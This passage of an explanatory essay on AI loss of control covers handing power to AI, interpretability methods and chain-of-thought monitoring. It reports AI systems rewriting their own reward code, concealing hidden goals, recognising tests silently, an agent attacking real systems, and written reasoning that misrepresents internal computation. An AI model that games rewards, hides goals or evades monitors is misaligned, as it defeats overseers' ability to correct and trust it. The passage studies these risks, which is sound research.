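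The review has two large gaps. It examines the properties one at a time, although a system that combined several might be much more dangerous than one with any one alone. It also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it misses the escape of July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened on the real internet, which partly answers the complaint about artificial settings, but the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it. Some gaps may never be filled, because an experiment realistic enough to settle whether an AI would take control might be too dangerous to run.

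The reviewers argue that weak results from present systems don't refute the theoretical argument, since the behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. This is consistent with the condition for resistance above. But the argument would be hard to trust if no present result could count against it, so it needs a prediction that could fail. One possible prediction is that resistance should become more common in experiments as models become more capable and more likely to succeed. If it didn't become more common over several generations of models, that would count against the argument.

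Training could also produce goals that nobody intended. In one of the experiments in the review, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasing scope for cheating. Less than 1% of the time, the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do so. Retraining them not to cheat did not eliminate this behavior. The series of tasks was artificial, and ordinary training might not have the same effect. Ordinary tests might also miss a model that seeks reward, because good work normally both scores well and satisfies users. To detect such a model, researchers would have to create a case in which the behavior that scores highest differs from what users want. A system that seeks reward has a wrong goal of the kind the argument requires, but this goal gives it a much stronger reason to interfere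 with its scoring than to run a country.

More varied training might make reward-seeking more likely, because seeking reward works on many kinds of task. In a simplified case where training consists of 10,000 attempts split evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With a thousand kinds of task, that trick has only ten chances, while a strategy that works on every kind still has 10,000.

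Developers vary the training to make models more generally useful, which might unintentionally encourage reward-seeking. Varied training could also encourage good habits, because honestly doing what the user asked is another strategy that works across many tasks. But wherever the grader makes mistakes, a model gets more reward for pleasing the grader than for doing what the user asked.

### What it means for a network to intend something

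Saying that a system intends to resist correction or gradually acquire influence could be a claim about its behaviour or about what happens inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can sensibly attribute a goal to anything whose behaviour they can predict by assuming it has one. By that standard, a chess program wants to win. In a traditional chess program, a programmer can also point to the code that scores positions and the code that searches for moves with better scores. If someone reverses the scoring, the program will try to lose. Nobody wrote such code into a neural network, and if training has produced something similar, it may be spread over billions of weights.

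Behaviour alone usually fits more than one goal. In the coin experiment, the system could have been seeking the coin or the place where it always lay, and researchers could easily find out which by moving the coin. To distinguish "help people" from "help people until it is safe to stop", they would have to give the system a real chance to take control, or a convincing imitation of one.

The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues have warned that research on scheming by AI could find humanlike strategy in behaviour that has a simpler explanation. They compare it to work in the 1970s, when researchers taught apes to use signs and credited some of them with language, a claim that later critics doubted. Language models have learned from many stories about rebellious machines, so a model that resists shutdown may be imitating those stories. This distinction matters less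 if the model has real tools, because it could delete a database even if it were only imitating a story.

The difference is harder to see when a system gains influence slowly. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system becomes responsible for staffing, then purchasing, then the budget. The system might represent its own authority internally and choose actions that increase it. Or it might have learned in training to request more data because that improved its results, and each request might happen to bring a new responsibility. Or managers might keep giving it more work because it does the work well. The hospital's records could look the same in all three cases.

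The managers could test the system by refusing the next extension. A system that aimed at authority would look for another way to get it, one that asked out of habit would repeat its request, and one that had merely earned the managers' trust would carry on with its existing work. However, a system that aimed at authority might also carry on quietly if it recognised the refusal as a test. To find out whether a quiet system was waiting or had no such aim, the managers would have to read its mechanism, and as long as nobody can do that, they would be guessing.

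They would also have trouble choosing a remedy, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is their own trust, they can stop giving the system more duties. If it is a bad habit in the system, retraining may remove it, but a flexible goal might reappear in another form. Distinguishing intended from accidental control therefore matters most when people are deciding what to do, and they may have to decide long before they can tell the two apart.

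### People who expect to hand over control

People may instead hand control to AI on purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," the developer said, but it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there considered such a handover one of the better outcomes.

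By early December the idea had a name, "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the species' future. Williams also reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, and it may be hard to distinguish people who want a handover from people who only expect one.

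Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks this expectation is the more common attitude. In a Harvard lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he described a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI that machines are bound to take over from humans in steering society, and he asked his audience not to accept it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they feel the outcome is "inevitable", not because they agree it is good, which also describes Teslo's developer.

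Others do endorse it. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, lists five versions of handover under discussion, including "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and "God". They could differ a great deal in how much control they take from people. In political theory, a night-watchman state does little more than prevent violence and theft, so an AI confined to that role would leave most of a society's choices to its people.

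One argument for handing control to AI is that refusing could lead to deaths. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and others argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. By the same reasoning, human driving would be hard to defend if self-driving cars were safer. Mills also reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

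Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from start to finish. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, and said that greater efficiency or security never justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams doubts Amodei's denial, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his other public statements. Whatever Amodei believes, the comparison with autocracy is a good answer to the argument that handing over control would save lives, because running better hospitals would not give a dictator the right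 to rule. His distinction between tasks and government is weaker, since an AI that completes enough tasks can end up governing.

The other main argument for handing over control is that every alternative is worse. Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor AI, so that people stay in charge and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says that this would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

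The case for handover depends heavily on whether people can stop or slow the development of superintelligence. Teslo's developer assumed they can't. If that is right and no one can control the result, a benevolent ruler may be the best remaining option. But the belief could help make itself true, because developers who think nothing can stop superintelligence have little reason to stop building it.

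### The case against a benevolent ruler

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public, so a small group would probably have to impose it or let it happen unannounced. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Sovereignty is about who has the right to decide, and a record of good decisions does not give an AI that right.

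Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. Passing a test would be strong evidence only if few non-benevolent systems could pass it. In a made-up example, inspectors start with even odds that a system is benevolent, and every benevolent system passes. If only one in ten of the others passes, a pass raises the chance of benevolence to 91%. If nine in ten of the others pass because they can work out what the inspectors want to see, a pass raises it to only 53%. Repeating the same tests would hardly help, because the same systems would pass again. Reward-seeking would be a particular problem, since a system that has learned to please its grader would be likely to pass.

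People would need much stronger evidence about an AI's character than about a human leader's before putting it in charge, because they might be unable to remove it and it might never die. A supporter could object that voters also choose leaders whose characters they cannot verify, but voters can remove a bad leader at the next election, and even a dictator eventually dies.

### Whether people could take back what they gave

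People can choose to give someone power without losing control. Voters let a parliament make thousands of decisions, but they can elect a different one. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, people who appoint an AI could also remain in control if it reliably achieved their goals and they could still change those goals. This arrangement would still be a singularity in the control sense, but people could end it.

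A permanent handover is different, even if everyone agrees to it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. His argument is about one person's life, but a generation that gives up control for good also binds its descendants, who never had a choice. A supporter might reply that every generation leaves its successors with arrangements they did not choose, such as borders and a changed climate. But the successors can usually try to renegotiate them, at least with other people.

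The rules for ending an AI's mandate could greatly affect how easily people can remove it. If the mandate continues until two-thirds of a parliament vote to end it, just over a third of the members can keep the AI in place. If it lapses every year unless two-thirds vote to renew it, the same share can remove the AI. The second rule is safer when people might become complacent, but it also means a temporary panic could remove an AI that was doing its job well. Someone who fully trusted the AI might therefore prefer to make its rule permanent, but the right to dismiss it is more valuable the less certain people are that it is benevolent.

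The right to take back control from an AI is of little use on its own. The AI would have to comply when its mandate ended, and people would have to be able to run hospitals, power grids and courts without it. They could test their own ability, for example by managing without the AI for one month each year. The AI's compliance is harder to test, because a system might return control after every rehearsal and refuse when the loss would be permanent. People might also stop wanting to dismiss the AI, and if it chose what they read and heard, a large majority for renewing its mandate would be weak evidence that it was ruling well.

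### Rule by a few people through AI

Some people favour handover because they fear what other humans would do with the same technology. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers and sorts the dangers into 13 categories. It lists "control", where AI systems act against human interests, separately from "power", where military, economic or political power is concentrated among those who hold the AI. If a few executives or officials ruled through an obedient superintelligence, most people would lose control of their future, but humans would still make the decisions, as in Wood's economic singularity.

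*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how well-meaning people could bring such a world closer. It criticises a plan, which Buterin attributes to Scott Alexander, for the "good" AI companies to build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible and then use the lead to make it safe. Buterin accepts that this plan is more careful than openly domineering plans to win the race, but says they are the same in practice, because in both a group that believes it is good builds the dangerous technology first and asks everyone else to trust it.

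The plan need not end in rule by that group, which might share its power or give it up. But other people would have few ways to make it do so, and the group would also have to decide whether to follow the AI's advice or overrule it. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the executives or the AI was in charge, because the same executives might give the orders in either case. The clearest test would be whether the executives could change their minds and have the system pursue the new aim as effectively as the old one. If it kept steering toward the old aim, or if they no longer understood its plans well enough to form a different view, they would be in much the same position as Lem's advisory board, which had a veto but no reason to use it.

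## Why AI systems are hard to understand, and how much can be read

Executives can lose track of what their own AI system is doing for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others. A system is opaque when people cannot say how or why it produces its outputs. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: the owner may keep the system secret, people may lack the expertise to read it, or it may work in a way that even experts with full access can't follow.

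A refused loan can involve all three. If the bank hides its program, a court can order it to disclose the code. If the applicant can't read code, a programmer can explain it. But if the program is a large neural network, the bank's own engineers may not know why it gave the applicant a low score, and neither disclosing the code nor knowing how to program would tell them. Several companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which ends the secrecy about the finished model, but the people who download it face the same problem as its makers.

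### A program without readable rules

A neural network has no written rule that its makers could look up, because each of its billions of weights can affect many different outputs. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls the weights "inscrutable numbers" and thinks people are not much better at understanding them than at finding thoughts inside a brain. This comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because researchers can read every number in a network exactly, run the same input again, and change any part to see what happens. Neuroscientists can't do that with a brain. Lem thought nobody would need to examine a black box in this way.

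AI systems are hard to understand because it is hard to make sense of so many numbers. A model with 100 billion weights may use each one every time it produces a word. A person who checked one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 3,200 years to check the calculation behind a single word. The list of multiplications would still not explain why the model produced that word. A useful explanation has to group the numbers into meaningful parts.

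AI systems are hard to understand neuron by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment on the human brain, in which a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Neurons in language models also respond to multiple concepts, often unrelated ones. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

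### Three colours in two numbers

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only two numbers in which to store three colours. If red had the first number to itself and blue had the second, there would be no room for green. But the network can give each colour a direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

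The network stores a mixture by adding the points for its colours. To check for a colour, it multiplies each of the stored point's two numbers by the matching number in that colour's direction, then adds the products to get a score. If each colour is either fully present or absent, the scores are as follows.

| Colours present | Stored point | Red score | Green score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
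| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Green and blue | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats any score above zero as a sign that the colour is present, it correctly identifies each colour on its own and every pair. When all three are fully present, they cancel out, and the result is the same as for no colour. Different mixtures of partial amounts can also give the same point. A dark red, at one third of full red, gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue.

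Someone studying only the first number would see 1 for red, 1/2 for red with green, and −1 for green with blue. All three colours affect this number, so it doesn't represent any one of them. The information about colour is in the directions, and a researcher who doesn't know the directions has to discover them.

Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active together, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference, because they were seldom active at the same time. Language seems well suited to this, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was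 very unclear how far their results applied to real networks, but later work has found many signs of superposition in language models.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved how many features can be active at once before a simple readout like the one in the table fails. Ignoring constant factors, for a layer with 10,000 neurons and a million possible features, the readout could be correct for almost all random combinations of about 700 active features. Even with an ideal arrangement of directions, it could be correct for every combination only up to about 100 active features. This matters for safety because an unusual situation or an attacker might produce exactly the combinations on which a usually reliable readout fails.

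Interference also makes it harder to analyse a whole model, because some apparent connections between features may be accidental effects of overlapping directions. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website about the inner mechanisms of networks, suggested in 2025 that analysing a whole model may depend on being able to ignore these accidental connections.

### Four ways to read a model

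Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained AI system computes internally. Three of their main methods examine the numbers that the network's neurons produce as it processes an input. A fourth way to understand a model is to read the reasoning it writes in ordinary language.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Internal activity on examples that people have labelled | A score for one property | Accuracy on new labelled examples |
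| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity on a large amount of text | A list of features and how active each one is | How well the features rebuild the original activity, and whether people can tell what they mean |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and the model's next word | A graph of the features that led to that word | Whether changing a feature has the effect that the graph predicts |
| Reading written reasoning | The text that a model writes before it answers or acts | A judgement about whether something is wrong | The share of known misbehaviour caught, and the number of false alarms |

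In the colour example, the direction (1, 0) would serve as a probe for red. Researchers find such a direction by collecting examples with and without a property, such as true and false statements, and fitting a simple formula that separates them. Probes take little enough computation to run on every word a model writes. However, a probe detects only a property that someone thought to look for. It also needs labelled examples, which nobody has for a kind of deception not yet seen. And a high score shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might detect that a sum is in a French textbook even if the language makes no difference to how the model adds.

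A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to turn the original network's activity into a long list of numbers, one for each feature and nearly all zero, and then to rebuild the activity from that list. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilding and the use of many features at once. In the colour example, an ideal autoencoder given the point for red with green would mark red and green as active and blue as inactive. People then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.

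The features often match recognisable concepts, but they never rebuild the network's activity perfectly, so some of it remains unexplained. Their names can also mislead, as when a researcher labels a feature "dishonesty" but it responds only to dishonesty in fiction. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests. When people already know what they are looking for, a method designed to find it may be more useful than one that searches for everything.

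### Tracing a circuit

A list of features shows what a network represents, but not the steps it takes to get from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method for following those steps in Anthropic's models.

The researchers first train a substitute for part of the model. Language models contain layers of ordinary neurons and a mechanism called attention, which moves information from one word to another. The substitute replaces the neurons with more readable units called features, only about a hundred of which are active at any word. Running on its own, the largest substitute for a small model picked the same next word as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only words that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

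To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute's errors so that its output matches the model's exactly. They then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so they remove the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

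Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes applying the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as a step toward its answer rather than simply reciting a memorised reply. The researchers had also expected to show that the model did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse, but found that it activated candidate rhymes before it began the line. When they suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

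Such interventions are the main test of a graph, because a substitute can reach the right answer through steps the model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues deactivated features one at a time and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The measured and predicted rankings of these effects had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions of an effect's direction were also fairly accurate one layer later, but errors grew as the effect passed through further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a model, but researchers still have to test each one on the model itself.

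The method fails badly on some prompts. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose option B because B carried the signal for a correct answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an answer. For example, Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer unless a familiar name suppresses that circuit. To explain why Claude invented facts about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to explain why the circuit was inactive.

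The most worrying failure involved a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. The model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The substitute model had learned from ordinary text and explained least when the input was strange, which is the kind of input that people trying to prevent harm would care about most.

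Tracing a model's circuits is also slow. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours for thirty words, a 3,000-word record of an agent's work would take 300 hours, even if longer texts were no harder per word. AI could do some of this reading, but people would then depend on how well they understood that AI.

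Other laboratories can at least check the results. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They compare the field to biology because nobody programmed the mechanisms it studies. If the comparison is right, understanding will probably grow case by case and remain incomplete, as it has in biology. Doctors, for example, often know that a drug works before they know why.

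### Better tools in 2026

Some of these gaps narrowed the next year. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, from a 2026 machine-learning conference, presents a method for identifying the signals that make attention focus on a particular pair of words. The method needs only a single run of the model and no substitute for it. This addresses the weakness that made the graph of the history question uninformative.

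In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) went further and turned a language model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model describes a list of internal numbers in words, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers closely match the originals. The descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal, for example, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context.

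The researchers used the tool while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, although it didn't say so in writing. The hospital managers in the earlier example would have needed this kind of information to interpret a quiet response to their test.

However, the training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, and these may not be true. A description could include a plausible but false detail that the second copy ignores, or the two copies could come to use a word in an unusual sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model with a deliberately planted fault. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the faulty model's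 training data.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) used another approach to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. Its tool measures how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect the words it produces. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern of activity found this way corresponds to a word, and that Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had a version that found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they presented it as preliminary in *Circuits Updates* (2026).

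These concepts are only a small part of what happens in the model. Gurnee and colleagues describe them as sitting on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The tool might reveal a plan to gain influence if the plan had to pass through the readable part, but it might miss a habit of asking for more data that training had built into the automatic part.

### Reading what the model writes

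Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. This is the easiest material to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also cautions that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could make chains of thought less informative.

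A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can mislead, even for a simple sum. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain sums from texts written by people, but developed its own method for doing them.

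That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that a model writes before answering can also be unfaithful. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the network. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that led there. At other times, such as when it worked out the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the internal ones, but a reader who sees only the text can't always tell whether they match.

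The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI systems are doing.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In early December 2026, that left between a few weeks and thirteen months, depending on whether "by 2027" meant the start or the end of that year. Interpretability tools had become useful in real investigations, but the evidence still fell well short of showing that they could reliably detect most problems.

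Anthropic's interpretability team had also spent years mainly trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved over the past year toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude and other systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including attacking real people and computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

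This gives up on full understanding, but perhaps not on Amodei's goal. A doctor can detect most diseases without knowing how every cell works. Detection may even improve faster if researchers focus on known kinds of misbehaviour, though they would then be more likely to miss a new kind.

It is also hard to know whether researchers have found most of the problems in a model, because nobody has a complete list. They can test their methods on faults planted deliberately, since they know what is there to find. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. The model tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but interpretability tools revealed features connected with it. Faults that arise on their own may be harder to find than those researchers know how to create.

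Another test would have two teams search the same model by different methods. If one team finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found, the second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it also found about half of all the problems, the model has about 30, and the two teams together have found 25 of them. This estimate is too low if there are problems that neither method can detect, and people most need to know about the problems that no current tool can detect.

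### Arguments that opacity is permanent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that better tools will never fully solve the problem. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), he claims that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A complete explanation would be too long or complicated for anyone to follow, and a shorter one would leave something out.

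That is probably true, and it applies to much else. Nobody can give a complete and comprehensible account of why a particular storm took the path it did, yet forecasters understand storms well enough to tell people when to leave. An incomplete explanation is good enough if the missing part doesn't affect the answer to the question. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger where a small omission could be decisive. For example, a model might behave well except when its input contains a certain phrase, and an explanation that covered 99.9999% of its behaviour could leave out that exception.

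Other arguments concern how much computation it takes to find an explanation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits with particular properties, such as the smallest set of units that produces a given behaviour. They proved that many of these problems are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. For many of the problems, even finding an approximate solution with guaranteed accuracy is intractable.

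A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. But researchers don't always need the smallest circuit. They could remove one unit at a time, put it back if the behaviour changed, and go through the remaining units again until removing any one of them would change the behaviour. For one prompt and 100 units, that takes at most 5,050 tests. The resulting circuit might be larger than necessary, and removing units in a different order might give a different one, but it could still show which parts produced the answer. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some less ambitious searches are tractable. Their results rule out an efficient method that always finds the best explanation, but don't establish how often a faster method finds one that is good enough.

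*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No checker can always correctly predict whether a program will cause harm. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any harmless program stops on a given input. A new program could run the harmless one on that input and then do something harmful if it stops. The new program would cause harm exactly when the original stops, so predicting whether it causes harm would also determine whether the original stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program and input.

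The proof shows that no checker can correctly judge every program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, anyone can verify that a program which prints "hello" and stops does nothing else. A checker can also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and a cautious society could run only the programs that the checker declares safe. This policy would exclude some harmless programs, but no one would have to decide the impossible cases.

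Researchers have already proved some properties of particular neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. The proofs covered whole ranges of positions and speeds, while ordinary tests would have covered only samples from those ranges.

Today's language models are far larger and take far more varied inputs. Turing's problem does not apply to a model that always stops after a fixed number of words, because in principle someone could run it on every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 words. A proof could avoid checking each one only if it could use some structure in the network.

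Someone would also have to state precisely what counts as harm. We can prove that a program never sends a message to a certain address, but proving that its advice will not damage a society is much harder, because that depends on facts outside the program, such as the human genetics in Lem's example.

### Whether developers could choose readable systems

All these difficulties are worse because people build a network they can't read and then try to read it. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that the opacity comes from this way of building AI and not from intelligence itself. Present networks have far more adjustable numbers than they strictly need, because the excess makes training easier. The numbers vary continuously, each neuron combines hundreds or thousands of inputs, and training does not organise them into separate parts with separate jobs.

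Almost everything else that engineers build has such parts. A mechanic who doesn't understand a car's engine control unit can still find it, test it alone and replace it. Erden accepts that a system which has learned from a huge amount of data can't be simple at every level, but thinks people could reasonably expect to understand it in outline, or to understand each level on its own. They could then correct one part without disturbing the rest, or give a robot a map of a building instead of making it learn the layout by exploring. Erden suggests that research on how evolution and embryonic development produce organised bodies could help engineers design AI that learns and still has a clear structure.

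The interpretability results partly support this view, since circuit tracing would be much easier if a network kept its knowledge of Texas in one labelled place. But the Dallas experiment shows that Erden goes too far in calling the internal structure of present AI totally incomprehensible, because people could find and change some of the structure that training had produced, although nobody had designed it.

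A more serious objection is that engineers have tried readable systems before. For decades, many AI researchers wrote explicit rules and logical procedures, and Erden acknowledges that these methods often struggled with language, complicated images and unpredictable surroundings. Neural networks succeeded at such tasks once there was enough computing power and data. The world may contain too many exceptions for any compact set of rules, and a structured system would then need millions of parts to perform as well. Even if each part were clear, their combined behaviour could still surprise everyone, as it can in an economy.

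Nobody will know how much performance a readable design would lose until someone builds one that can compete with the best networks. A small loss might be acceptable in medicine or the courts, where people are entitled to reasons. If the loss is large, a company that chose a readable system would face pressure from rivals that had not, the same pressure that leads companies to delegate decisions to AI.

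## Whether people would notice that AI was directing events

Opaque AI worries many people because they think it could take charge of events without their knowledge. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. People do not understand how AI systems reach their outputs.
2. Without that understanding, they cannot tell where the outputs are leading.
3. AI could therefore direct events without people noticing.

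The first step is roughly true. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Researchers have since learned to read parts of them, but still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model. The second step is more doubtful, because people can often tell where something is leading without knowing how it works. A patient can notice that a new pill causes drowsiness without knowing any pharmacology.

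### Wiener's warning about time

Norbert Wiener made the argument more carefully in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they built "sooner or later". But he said this might take them longer than the machine took to do its work, or even generations, and by then their criticism would be useless.

Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. A programmer chose which features of a position the program should consider, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. The program then studied past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, and people who played against it found its strategy original. Many people at the time believed that a machine could produce only what people had put into it, and that its makers could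 therefore always step in and change its policy. Wiener thought such programs showed otherwise, because their designers no longer effectively understood many of the steps behind a move.

An off switch would not solve the problem because, as Wiener argued, people might be able to stop a machine but not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because the nerves don't transmit the position of the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

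We can write his warning as a condition. Let U be the time people need to understand what a machine is doing, A the time they need to act, and H the time until the harm is irreversible. People can prevent the harm only if

U + A < H

Suppose the factory makes a million unsaleable bottles a month and the owner can afford to lose four million, so H is four months. If sales figures take three months to arrive and winding down production takes two, the owner is a month too late. Monthly figures would cut U from three months to one and save the business. Stopping production faster could also save it, as could a loan covering another two million bottles. None of these remedies requires the owner to know how the machine plans its work, because "understand" here means knowing what the machine is doing to the business.

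Wiener, best known for worrying about machines that are too fast for people, pointed out that the same difficulty arises when people are the faster ones. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, and an individual scientist sees only a small part of it. The development of a whole society is similar. H might be several decades, but U could be longer if each year's change is too small to notice.

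### How large numbers reveal a small influence

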